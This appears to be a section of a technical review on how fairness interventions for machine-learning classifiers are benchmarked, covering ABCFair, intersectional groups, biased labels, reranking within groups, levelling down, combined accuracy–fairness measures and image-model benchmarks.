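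| Method | What it does | AUROC, soft violation under 0.01 | Accuracy, hard violation under 0.01 | Accuracy, hard violation under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data repairer | Removes the link between features and group | – | – | – |
| Label flipping | Changes recorded outcomes | 81.2 | – | 78.7 |
| Learning fair representations | Rewrites records to hide group | – | – | – |
| Prevalence sampling | Over- or undersamples groups | – | – | 78.8 |
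| Fairret norm | Adds a fairness penalty | 81.2 | – | 78.8 |
| Fairret KL | Adds a different penalty | 81.1 | – | 78.5 |
| LAFTR | Penalises representations that reveal group | 65.4 | – | – |
| Prejudice remover | Adds a fairness penalty | 81.2 | – | 78.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Retrains on weighted examples | 70.5 | 49.6 | 72.3 |
| Group thresholds | Cruz and Hardt's post-processing | 69.5 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

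Group thresholds lower AUROC by almost 12 points under soft parity but don't reduce accuracy under hard parity. At the strictest hard-parity limit, the only other method with a result is exponentiated gradient, which performs no better than chance.

AUROC falls because group thresholds return only a yes or a no, which can't rank two people who get the same answer. Suppose a bank's model gives two repayers scores of 0.9 and 0.45, and two defaulters 0.4 and 0.1. Both repayers outrank both defaulters, so AUROC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first repayer gets a yes. That person still outranks both defaulters, but the second repayer now ties with them, and AUROC falls to 75%.

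For any yes-or-no output, the positive person wins the comparison with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), and the two tie if both get a yes or both get a no. Adding half of the ties gives

AUROC = ½ × (1 + TPR − FPR),

which is balanced accuracy. An AUROC of 69.5% therefore means that the true positive rate is 39 points above the false positive rate. The fairness adjustment itself has little to do with the loss. When Defrance and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.05, which the untreated model already meets, the thresholds still reached only 69.6%.

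Exponentiated gradient also produces decisions, but that does not explain all of its poor results. Even under loose fairness limits, its accuracy on decisions is 72.3%, well below the untreated model's. It was among the strongest alternatives to post-processing in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, so the way ABCFair combined it with a neural network may partly explain the poor results.

Methods designed for scores have the opposite weakness, because groups with equal average scores can still receive unequal decisions. If everyone in Group A scores 0.4, while half of Group B scores 0.8 and the other half 0, both groups average 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts half of Group B and nobody from Group A. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to the usual demographic parity gap, which can be zero even when the model treats the groups differently.

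Defrance and colleagues recommend choosing the version of the metric that matches how people will use the output. The scores matter if a caseworker sees them and makes the final decision. If the software itself accepts or rejects applicants, the decisions matter, and the case for group thresholds is much stronger. A bank could use the thresholds only for decisions and keep the original scores for ranking, but those scores would still favour one group.

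### Two groups, parallel groups and intersections

ABCFair defines groups in three ways. The binary format has one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The parallel format groups people by several attributes, one at a time, such as sex and then age. The intersectional format makes every combination, such as older women, a separate group.

Suppose a bank accepts 60% of younger men, 40% of older men, 40% of younger women and 60% of older women, and the four groups are the same size. It accepts 50% of men, women, younger people and older people alike, so the parallel violation is zero. The intersectional violation is 0.2, because the 40% rate for older men is a fifth below the overall rate of 50%.

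The intersectional violation can never be smaller than the parallel one for the same attributes. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women. An average can't be further from the overall rate than the furthest of its parts, so splitting a group leaves the largest deviation the same or increases it. On ACSPublicCoverage, where the attributes are sex, age and race, it increased considerably:

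| Metric, measured on the untreated model's scores | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity violation | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity violation | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

A developer who looked only at the binary column might conclude that the model needs no intervention. Yet the average score of at least one combination of sex, age and race is 48% away from the overall average. Small groups also give noisier rates, which can inflate the largest violation, but this data set has over a million records. Noise probably explains little of the increase here. (For decisions, the paper gives an intersectional violation of 0.31 and a parallel one of 0.50, which is impossible. The first figure is probably a misprint, since seven of the ten methods failed to get below 0.75 at any strength.)

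Finer groups also change the ranking of methods. With two groups, label flipping did as well as any method in the benchmark, meeting the strictest soft limit on demographic parity with no loss of AUROC. With intersectional groups, it could not get the demographic parity violation below 0.35. The fairret KL method got it below 0.20 and kept its AUROC of 81.2%, while the fairret norm method and prejudice remover lost about two points of AUROC.

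The methods do not have an equal chance of success here, because only the two fairret methods can target parallel groups, and the learning fair representations method can handle only two groups. A method's target therefore includes a way of defining groups as well as a metric. Theoretical work on the best possible fair classifier has also usually assumed a single sensitive attribute, often with two values, according to Yang, Huang and Chang, who extend it to several attributes.

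### Improvements on metrics a method does not target

Defrance and colleagues also used these tables to check whether methods improve metrics they were not designed for. They conclude that when in-processing methods improve one metric, they improve all of them, while pre-processing methods have more specific effects. Their main evidence is that prejudice remover and LAFTR cannot be aimed at equal opportunity but still achieved it efficiently.

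Prejudice remover targets demographic parity, but with intersectional groups it still cut the equal opportunity violation from 0.31 to below 0.10 and kept an AUROC of 78.3%. Fairret KL, which can target equal opportunity, kept 81.1%. The mismatch between prejudice remover's target and the metric may have lowered its AUROC by up to three points, but it also trailed fairret KL by two points on demographic parity.

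LAFTR's results are less consistent. With two groups it kept an AUROC of 80.8% at a limit of 0.005, but with intersectional groups its AUROC fell to 61.7% at a limit of 0.10. With parallel or intersectional groups it did well only when the limit was close to the untreated model's violation. For parallel groups, for example, the untreated model's violation is 0.22, and LAFTR had an AUROC of 80.1% at a limit of 0.20.

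The claim about pre-processing also has an exception. With two groups, prevalence sampling met the strictest limit for equal opportunity but not for demographic parity, and label flipping met both. Neither method has a listed target. With finer groups, the pre-processing methods did struggle on both metrics. Of these, only learning fair representations met the strictest limit for intersectional groups, on demographic parity, with an AUROC of 63%.

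### Human guesses and real exam results

Most data sets contain one label per person, and researchers use it both to train the model and to evaluate it. If the label is a prejudiced employer's decision, a model that corrects the prejudice will appear less accurate. Testing whether it is really less accurate requires a second, fairer label for the same people, which few data sets have.

The SchoolPerformance data set covers 856 secondary-school pupils. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how it was made. An existing data set recorded whether the pupils had passed an exam, along with details such as their study time and alcohol consumption. Participants recruited online each saw eight pupils' profiles, ranked the pupils and predicted their marks. Some participants first saw material that encouraged a stereotype about boys, either three examples in which two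 boys did badly and a girl did well, or a graph suggesting that risk factors such as absences harm boys more.

The guesses turned out to be biased against boys. These are the rates when Lenders converts the rankings into passes and fails:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Guessed to pass | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Guessed to pass, among those who passed | 85.0% | 69.7% |
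| Guessed to pass, among those who failed | 25.4% | 8.5% |

Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, then scored them against both the guesses and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The ranking of methods also reversed, as those with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results.

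A rough calculation shows how the same change can lower accuracy on the guesses and raise it on the exam results. Suppose a model reproduces the guesses exactly. To give boys the same pass rate as girls, it must change 76 boys from fail to pass. All 76 changes are errors when measured against the guesses, so accuracy falls from 100% to 91%. But 105 of the 180 boys who were guessed to fail had passed the exam. If the model picks the 76 at random from the 180, about 44 of the changes will be right and 32 wrong, so accuracy on the exam results rises from 78.6% to about 80%.

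Switching from one set of labels to the other changes a model's accuracy but not its demographic parity violation. The switch can also change its equal opportunity violation. The imagined model has no gap in true positive rates when measured against the guesses, but a 15-point gap when measured against the exam results.

### What 856 pupils can show

One small data set can show that a ranking can depend on the labels, but not that fairness generally improves accuracy, and Lenders warns against overgeneralising from it. If the researchers held back a fifth of the pupils for testing, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

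Part of the gain also has a simpler explanation. Because 707 of the 856 pupils passed, a model that predicts a pass for everyone is 82.6% accurate on the exam results and has no selection gap. The accuracies in ABCFair's chart of these results range from roughly 74% to 82%. Any method that makes the model predict more passes will therefore tend to improve both measures, even if it learns nothing about which boys the participants misjudged.

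Lenders's own test on the same data gave less encouraging results. Massaging, which changes the recorded outcomes of people near the decision boundary, and exponentiated gradient both looked effective on the guesses. On the exam results, they narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than no intervention. Lenders calls this "window dressing" because the methods equalised the pass rates without identifying the pupils who deserved to pass. ABCFair's chart omits three of its ten methods, including exponentiated gradient and label flipping (the method most similar to massaging), so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

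The exam results are a less biased label, but they still have some bias, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. Some families can pay for private lessons, which would affect the results. This matters particularly for parents' education, which ABCFair uses as a second sensitive attribute.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a later study of the same pupils, supports the reversal. It proposes a method in which the developer writes down assumptions about how the bias arose. This method predicted the exam results better than the other methods did, but the other methods wrongly appeared better when the guesses were used as the test labels. Although a different team did this study, it reused the same sample and was testing its own method.

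### Adding bias to fairer data

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, obtained larger samples by taking student data in which men and women had nearly equal pass rates, treating these data as fair, and adding bias themselves. The largest datasets cover 7,040 students on a science course and 7,632 on a social science course. To bias the labels, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores by a fixed amount, added random noise, and applied the original pass mark. At a bias strength of 0.3 and with marks from 0 to 20, each male student loses three marks.

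They then trained models on the biased data, applied eight pre- and post-processing methods, and tested the resulting models on both the biased and the original data. On the science course, reject option classification performed best on the original labels when tuned to the selection gap or the TPR gap, although it looked poor on the biased ones. Massaging, equalised-odds post-processing and deleting the sensitive attribute looked good on the biased labels but were much less accurate on the original ones. The reversal therefore also occurs in a data set eight times as large, though the bias there is artificial.

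The best method also depended on the kind of bias. In another experiment, Legast and colleagues left the labels unchanged and removed people from the data, mostly low scorers from the disadvantaged group. Reweighing then worked well, but reject option classification made the results worse. Removing the low scorers had already made the disadvantaged group look stronger than it was, and reject option classification can only accept more of that group. With this kind of bias, even demographic parity is misleading when measured on the biased test data, because the people in the sample no longer represent their group.

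Legast and colleagues conclude that, when the test data are fair, fairness does not conflict with accuracy and demographic parity does not conflict with equalised odds. Their choice of data largely guarantees the second conclusion, because the two metrics are compatible when base rates are equal. To draw the same conclusion about a data set such as Adult, one would have to believe that men and women would have equal incomes in a fair world and that the labels should reflect that world. Defrance and colleagues also say that the census tasks have no label bias, though they may have other biases, so the reversal on the pupils' data is no reason to expect one on ACSPublicCoverage.

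### Data preparation and the user's choice

Two studies can use the same metric and the same named task but different data. ABCFair drops the details of ancestry and type of disability from ACSPublicCoverage, and its untreated neural network is 78.8% accurate. Cruz and Hardt's best model for this task, which used gradient boosting, reached 80.8%. Either the features or the base model could explain the difference. *Bias Begins with Data* cites several studies in which seemingly minor choices of this kind changed the fairness results significantly.

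The Fair Fairness Benchmark (Han and colleagues, 2024, *FFB*) makes in-processing methods comparable by running them all through one pipeline, and it covers 45,079 experiments. Legast and colleagues credit it with consistent data preparation but note that its test labels are as biased as its training labels. Researchers can't determine which labels to trust from a shared pipeline alone.

Defrance and colleagues leave the remaining choices to the practitioner, who should pick the metric, groups and type of output that suit the task, set a limit on the fairness violation, and use the method that performs best within it. Their software produces a table for any combination. Seven sets of labels, seven metrics and two kinds of output give 98 possible tables, and the three ways of defining groups bring the number of charts to 294.

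This suits a hospital that knows what it needs, but 294 charts also give a company plenty of room for fairness hacking unless it has to choose beforehand. Few methods will suit some choices. In ABCFair, for example, only the two fairret methods can aim at predictive parity. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit that can optimise any metric based on true and false positives and negatives, so a user with an unusual metric need not rely on a method built for another one. But these metrics are calculated from decisions, so a user who cares about average scores would still need a different tool.

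## What a gap between groups leaves out: accuracy, number accepted, and who gains or loses

Two models can have the same gap on the same fairness metric and still treat people very differently. One may accept twice as many applicants as the other, or may have closed the gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group while the other rejected more people from both groups. A ranking on that metric alone doesn't show these differences, so researchers have to control for them or report them next to the gap.

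### Models that accept different numbers of people

Banks usually have limited money to lend, and employers have limited posts to fill. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) object that fairness methods change the number of people a model accepts, so benchmarks that directly compare the methods' decisions compare "apples to oranges". They trained a small neural network on each of five data sets and applied seven methods with default settings. The table shows their results for Adult, where 23.9% of people have a high income. The last column gives AUROC separately for women and men.

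| Method | Accepted | Accuracy | Selection gap | AUROC, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.7% | 80.6% | 0.260 | 81.1 / 82.6 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.5% | 76.6% | 0.005 | 50.1 / 50.8 |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 82.5% | 0.164 | 82.4 / 83.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 82.0% | 0.090 | 83.4 / 84.3 |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 17.8% | 81.0% | 0.139 | 78.9 / 81.6 |
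| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 72.8% | 0.055 | 81.1 / 82.6 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 15.1% | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.1 / 82.6 |
| Group thresholds | 16.7% | 79.3% | 0.005 | 81.1 / 82.6 |

Learning fair representations rejects almost everyone, which on Adult is enough for an accuracy of about 76%. It looks both fairer and more accurate than reject option classification, but within each sex its scores rank people no better than chance. A bank that had to accept 23.9% of each sex using such scores would be right only about 64% of the time. Reject option classification keeps the ordinary model's scores, which are far more informative.

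Goethals and colleagues propose a correction in two steps:

1. Compare the methods' scores instead of their decisions, using AUROC overall and within each group. AUROC does not depend on a threshold.
2. Set the thresholds afterwards, so that the model accepts the required number of people and satisfies the chosen fairness metric. With demographic parity and room for 20% of applicants, the bank accepts the top 20% of each group.

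After the second step, only the order of people within each group affects who gets a loan. This changes how the methods rank on Adult, where the disparate impact remover has the highest accuracy but adversarial debiasing orders people best within both groups, women and men.

The change is larger on Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. The Meta Fair Classifier was 69.5% accurate there, against 81.2% for the ordinary model. It accepted only 20.3% of people, although about 47.6% had such an occupation. It therefore had to reject at least 27.3% of people wrongly, and even a perfect ranking could not have raised its accuracy above 72.7%. Yet its AUROC was slightly higher than the ordinary model's for both women (89.0% against 88.4%) and men (85.2% against 84.8%). If both models accepted the same number from each group, they would probably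 be about equally accurate. (The paper lists the share with a high-level occupation as 52.4%, but a model that accepted everyone was 47.6% accurate, so the list seems to have the two outcomes the wrong way round.)

AUROC, however, averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A bank that can accept only 5% of applicants needs to know how well a model ranks the top applicants, so comparing methods at that acceptance rate is more informative. A court, by contrast, does not have to release a set share of defendants, so the number released is part of the result, and researchers should report it rather than equalise it across methods.

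### Reordering people within a group

To measure how much each method changed the order of people within a group, Goethals and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means that the order is unchanged, and 0 means that half of all pairs have swapped places. Among women in Adult, tau was 0.78 for adversarial debiasing, so 11% of pairs swapped. It was 0.64 for the Meta Fair Classifier (18%) and 0.002 for learning fair representations (50%). The disparate impact remover, which by design preserves the order of each feature's values within a group, still swapped 14% of pairs. On the Dutch data it swapped less than 1%.

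Group thresholds and equalised-odds post-processing both leave the scores unchanged. Group thresholds also keep people in the same order, but this version of equalised-odds post-processing reverses decisions at random, so a woman with a low score may get a loan while a woman with a higher score loses hers. Tau does not measure this because it compares only scores.

Whether reordering is a fault depends on how the bias arose. Suppose men and women with the same education deserve the same score, but a model trained on biased records gives every woman 90% of the score she deserves. The order among women is still correct, and lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 removes the bias. Reordering them could only introduce errors. But if the records undervalue mothers more than other women, the order among women is wrong and a good method should change it.

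Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, prove that under each of several assumptions about bias, the bias preserves the order of people within each group. A developer who thinks the reordering is justified must therefore reject all of those assumptions. Goethals and colleagues note that the methods they tested reorder people without explicitly assuming any bias within groups. They recommend pre- and in-processing only if it improves the ranking within groups. Otherwise, they recommend using the ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group, provided that the law allows this and the developer knows each person's group.

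Some of the reordering may not come from the fairness interventions. Two networks trained without an intervention can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same person, and Goethals and colleagues compared every method with only one such network. Comparing several of these networks with each other would show how much reordering to expect from retraining alone.

### Closing a gap by helping or by harming

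In the lending example, in-processing and post-processing both closed the TPR gap. With in-processing, 40 more of Group B's repayers and 20 fewer of Group A's get loans. With post-processing, 25 more of Group B's and 50 fewer of Group A's do. A bank could also close the gap by accepting 60% of repayers in each group, down from 83% and 67%. That would leave both groups worse off, which is called levelling down.

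On real data, the gap between groups can shrink even though both groups are accepted less often. On the Adult dataset, the disparate impact remover reduced the selection gap between men and women from 0.260 to 0.164. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so the figures imply that the share of men accepted fell from 33% to 23% and the share of women from 7.3% to 6.4%.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* examined how common this is on tabular data. It applied eight methods to 32 combinations of data set, sensitive attribute and model, with 20 random splits each, and tracked each group's rates. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of the 256 cases and fell in 3%. The privileged group's selection rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. True positive rates showed the same pattern. The paper calls this a zero-sum trade-off.

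The average changes were modest. These are the figures for five of the methods, in percentage points:

| Method | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | TPR, privileged | TPR, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighing | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairSMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
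| FairMask | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

(FairSMOTE adds artificial records until every combination of group and outcome is equally common. FairMask replaces each person's recorded sensitive attribute with a guess based on their other features.)

"Zero-sum" describes the direction of these changes better than their size. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate much more than it raised the other group's, while with FairSMOTE the increase was much larger than the decrease. Averages also hide extreme cases. In one task, FairSMOTE cut the privileged group's true positive rate from 54% to 18%.

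The paper also reports effect sizes using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a run with the method gives a higher rate than a run without it, minus the probability that it gives a lower one. Values of at least 0.428 in either direction count as large. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose by a large effect in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell by a large effect in 31.3% to 62.5%. The unprivileged group's true positive rate rose by a large effect in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell by a large effect in 25.0% to 62.5%. A large delta means that a change was consistent between runs, but the change itself can be as small as one or two percentage points.

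According to *Software Fairness Dilemma*, one earlier study of image models found worse performance for every group, and another, covering images and text, found that methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. This may be because large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, even under a fairness constraint, and then do badly on new data. The tabular models, by contrast, still made errors on 9% of their training data, and their rates changed in the same way on training and test data.

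The difference may also depend partly on what researchers count as a benefit. A higher selection rate gives a group more loans, but it doesn't mean the model predicts that group better. *Software Fairness Dilemma* found that the unprivileged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of cases. It also counts this as a benefit because more people get the favourable outcome, although borrowers who then default may not consider the loan a benefit.

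To help the unprivileged group without harming the privileged one, the paper then applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and left the other group's predictions unchanged. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, this kept the unprivileged group's gains, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable in 28 of 32 tasks. However, the selection gap was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. Ranking the two versions by that gap would therefore favour using MirrorFair on everyone, which takes more away from the privileged group.

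This solution requires the bank to accept more people. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 when MirrorFair was applied to everyone. For a bank with 2,000 applicants, that 1-point difference means 20 more loans. If the number of loans is fixed, any method that gives a loan to one more person must deny one to someone else.

### Distance to the optimum

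Researchers who want a single winner often combine accuracy and fairness in one number. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, introduced one such measure to fairness research, the distance to the optimum. It converts the gap into a fairness score (1 minus the gap), divides accuracy and fairness by the best values in the comparison, and calculates the straight-line distance to the point (1, 1):

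distance = √[(1 − accuracy / best accuracy)² + (1 − fairness / best fairness)²].

A smaller distance is better. They used it to compare ways of balancing the BiasBios training data, with a gap that combines the differences in true positive rates over all 28 occupations. Giving men and women equal total weight led to an accuracy of 82.3% and a gap of 15.6 points. Giving every combination of gender and occupation equal weight led to 74.7% and 7.4 points. The best values in this comparison were an accuracy of 82.3% and a fairness of 92.6%, so the distances are:

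- Equal weight by gender: accuracy 82.3/82.3 = 1, fairness 84.4/92.6 = 0.911, distance 0.089.
- Equal weight by gender and occupation: accuracy 74.7/82.3 = 0.908, fairness 92.6/92.6 = 1, distance 0.092.

The first method is narrowly ahead. But the same paper has a larger comparison, in which the best accuracy is 82.4% and the best fairness is 94.4%. With these reference values, the distances become 0.106 for the first method and 0.095 for the second, so the second is ahead. Neither model has changed, so the order depends on which other methods the researcher included.

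A fixed reference point would prevent this, but the measure would still weigh accuracy against fairness at a fixed rate. Losing 1% of the best accuracy counts as much as losing 1% of the best fairness. A hospital and an advertiser would probably want different weightings, but the formula applies the same one to both.

### Area under the performance–fairness curve

Most methods have a setting for their strength, so before calculating a distance the researcher must pick one setting per method. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough: Standardizing Evaluation and Model Selection for Fairness Research in NLP*, showed how much this matters. (Majumder and colleagues' paper on clusters of metrics has the same main title.) They compared four methods on BiasBios, with groups defined by gender and by whether a person's home country is wealthy. INLP repeatedly removes directions that reveal group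 membership from the numbers representing a text. ADV, DADV and A-ADV are versions of adversarial debiasing. Each of the four wins under at least one rule for picking the setting:

| Rule for picking the setting | Method with the smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance on the development data | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | INLP |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness up by at least 5 or 10 points | A-ADV |
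| Highest fairness | DADV |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 5 points of accuracy | DADV |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | ADV |

Choosing the setting with the highest fairness score can produce a very inaccurate model. INLP's fairest model scored 100% on fairness but was only 29.8% accurate. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so the model probably labelled everybody a professor.

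Han, Baldwin and Cohn therefore propose measuring the whole curve. They plot the best accuracy a method achieves at each level of fairness and calculate the area under it, so nobody has to pick a setting. Here is an invented example with two methods:

| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of method X | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of method Y | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

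The area of each strip is its width, 0.1, times the average of the accuracies at its two ends. The areas sum to 0.0795 + 0.0770 + 0.0675 = 0.224 for X and 0.0785 + 0.0755 + 0.0720 = 0.226 for Y. Y has the larger total area, although X is at least as accurate at every listed level up to 0.80. If the bank would never go beyond 0.80, only the first two strips matter, and X has the larger total, 0.157 to 0.154.

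The total area weights every level of fairness equally, including levels at which the model is useless. Han, Baldwin and Cohn also offer a partial area, restricted to acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness, but someone has to choose the limits. With a single limit on the violation, the comparison becomes the one Defrance and colleagues use. On BiasBios, DADV had the largest total area, at 44.5 against 44.0 for A-ADV, a small lead given that the accuracy of some selected models varied by several points between runs.

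### Fairea's random baseline

A model can become fairer simply by becoming less accurate, since random decisions favour no group. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to set a minimum standard. The tool overwrites a random subset of the ordinary model's predictions, in steps from 10% to 100%, as described in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023). Accuracy and the gap between groups both shrink as more predictions are overwritten, which gives a baseline curve. A fairness method should at least lose less accuracy than random overwriting does for the same reduction in the gap.

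Fairea sorts results into five regions, which *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) lists as win-win, good, inverted, bad and lose-lose. A win-win result improves both accuracy and fairness, and a lose-lose result worsens both. An inverted result is more accurate but less fair. A result that is fairer but less accurate is good if it falls above the baseline and bad if it falls below.

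The baseline depends on what replaces the original predictions. In Goethals and colleagues' results for Adult, the ordinary model was 80.6% accurate with a selection gap of 0.260, and reject option classification was 72.8% accurate with a gap of 0.055. To shrink the gap that far at random, one must overwrite about 79% of the predictions, because 0.21 × 0.260 = 0.055. The baseline accuracy is then:

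- If rejections replace them: 0.21 × 80.6% + 0.79 × 76.1% = 77%.
- If acceptances replace them: 0.21 × 80.6% + 0.79 × 23.9% = 36%.

Reject option classification is therefore "bad" by the first baseline and "good" by the second. Most people in Adult have a low income, so rejecting people at random lowers accuracy only slightly. The first baseline is the stricter test, but it also favours models that accept few people. At a gap of 0.055, the first baseline's model accepts about 5% of people, while reject option classification accepts 39%.

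Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% the trade-off was worse than the baseline, and in 34% the method reduced accuracy and increased bias. Chen and colleagues later applied the same approach to their 17 methods, using more measures of predictive quality. Quality fell significantly in 53% of cases, fairness improved significantly in 46%, and both got worse in 25%. The proportion with better fairness ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the fairness metric, so even whether these methods usually seem to work depends on the researcher's choice of metric.

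## Image classifiers and language models compared on shared metrics

Cruz and Hardt's experiment used only tabular data. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 13 methods against ordinary training on seven image datasets.

| Data set | Images | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair or not | Men, women |
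| UTKFace | 23,000 | Male or female | White, other |
| FairFace | 100,000 | One of seven ethnic categories | Men, women |
| Facet | 30,000 | Face visible or not | Men, women |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant or benign skin lesion | Younger, older |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant or benign skin condition | Lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Water bird or land bird | Water, land background |

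The base model was ResNet-18, a small image network that had already learned from a large general collection of pictures. Tan and colleagues scored every method on demographic parity, equalised odds, the accuracy gap between the two groups, and the accuracy of the worse-off group. (Their equalised-odds score averages the gaps instead of taking the larger one. On the two medical data sets, AUROC replaces accuracy.)

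### Choosing one model per method

Each method produces a different model for every combination of settings, so Tan and colleagues needed a rule for picking one. They used validation data and considered only how accurate each model was for each group:

1. Among the ordinary models, take the one closest to the best accuracy that any of them reached for each group. This is the distance to the optimum, with the two groups' accuracies as its axes.
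2. For each fairness method, look for models that are more accurate than this ordinary model for both groups, and take the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
3. If there are none, take a model that helps the worse-off group at the other group's expense, again with the smallest gap.
4. If there are none of those either, take the model closest to the ordinary one, even though it is worse for both groups.

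The rule guards against levelling down. But a developer who wanted demographic parity would choose differently, because the rule never considers selection rates.

### How often each method beat ordinary training

Tan and colleagues conclude that many fairness methods do not reliably outperform a well-tuned ordinary model, and that none is best in every case. Their averages over five runs show how much the results depend on the metric. For five of the methods, the table gives the number of data sets, out of seven, on which each did better than the ordinary model.

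| Method | Accuracy or AUROC | Accuracy gap | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| FSCL | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GapReg | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| MCDP | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

RandAugment is a data augmentation method that randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images without using group membership. FSCL trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly, regardless of group. GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for differences between groups. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group on which the model currently performs worst.

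On demographic parity alone, MCDP beat the ordinary model on every data set, but it lost accuracy. On CelebA, it cut the gap in how often the model predicts wavy hair from 33 points to 7, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. The ordinary model is therefore competitive when accuracy is also considered, but it is less fair than the penalty methods on the metrics they target.

Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation first, because it raised accuracy without harming either group. This is good advice for a hospital that wants fewer mistakes for all its patients. Their claim that augmentation consistently improves parity is harder to support. The accuracy gap between groups grew on five of the seven data sets, since the better-off group often gained more. On FairFace, for instance, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%, while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Many of these changes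 are smaller than the variation between runs.

The counts for the medical data also need careful interpretation. OxonFair scored above 99 out of 100 on both demographic parity and equalised odds for HAM10000, where only 14% of lesions are malignant. A model that labels nearly every lesion benign would also score this high, and its AUROC would not show this.

Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, the easiest test, but rarely did so on pictures of people. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct than a difference between social groups, and they advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness methods.

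### What the optimiser alone can do

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Researchers often pick one and keep it for every method and data set. Tan and colleagues trained the ordinary model with four common optimisers and got these results:

| Data set | SGD: accuracy / gap | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.6 / 6.8 | 86.1 / 7.9 | 86.5 / 7.7 | 86.7 / 7.3 |
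| UTKFace | 92.0 / 3.3 | 92.8 / 2.3 | 92.9 / 2.7 | 92.8 / 3.6 |
| Facet | 67.6 / 4.3 | 66.3 / 4.2 | 67.5 / 6.8 | 67.6 / 6.0 |
| Fitz17k (AUROC) | 89.7 / 2.9 | 89.6 / 2.3 | 91.4 / 2.1 | 91.4 / 3.5 |

No optimiser was best throughout. On UTKFace, GapReg had an accuracy of 92.5% and a gap of 1.9 points. The gap was 1.4 points smaller than for an ordinary model trained with SGD, but only 0.4 points smaller than for one trained with Adam. GapReg was more accurate than the SGD model and slightly less accurate than the Adam model. A researcher who never tried Adam on the ordinary model would credit GapReg with an improvement that mostly came from the optimiser.

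On Fitz17k, switching to AdamW improved the ordinary model about as much as data augmentation did. The search in the main comparison covered only SGD and Adam, so even its carefully tuned ordinary model could probably have been better. The choice of optimiser usually mattered more than batch size (how many pictures the network processes at once) or network size, causing the largest variation in 23 of the 35 combinations of data set and measure.

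### Why equal tuning effort belongs to a fair comparison

Trying more settings gives a method more chances to look good. Suppose a fairness method has no effect, and different settings of the same model give accuracy gaps that average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A researcher who trains the ordinary model once should expect a gap of 4 points. If the researcher then tries 100 settings of the useless method and keeps the smallest gap, it should be about 2 points, assuming the gaps are normally distributed. The method would appear to halve the gap only because the researcher kept the best of 100 results.

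Tan and colleagues therefore ran 100 to 200 searches for each method on each data set, varying the learning rate, the optimiser, the weight decay and the method's own settings. This took over 10,000 hours on A100 processors. They criticise Defrance and colleagues' benchmark for using fixed settings.

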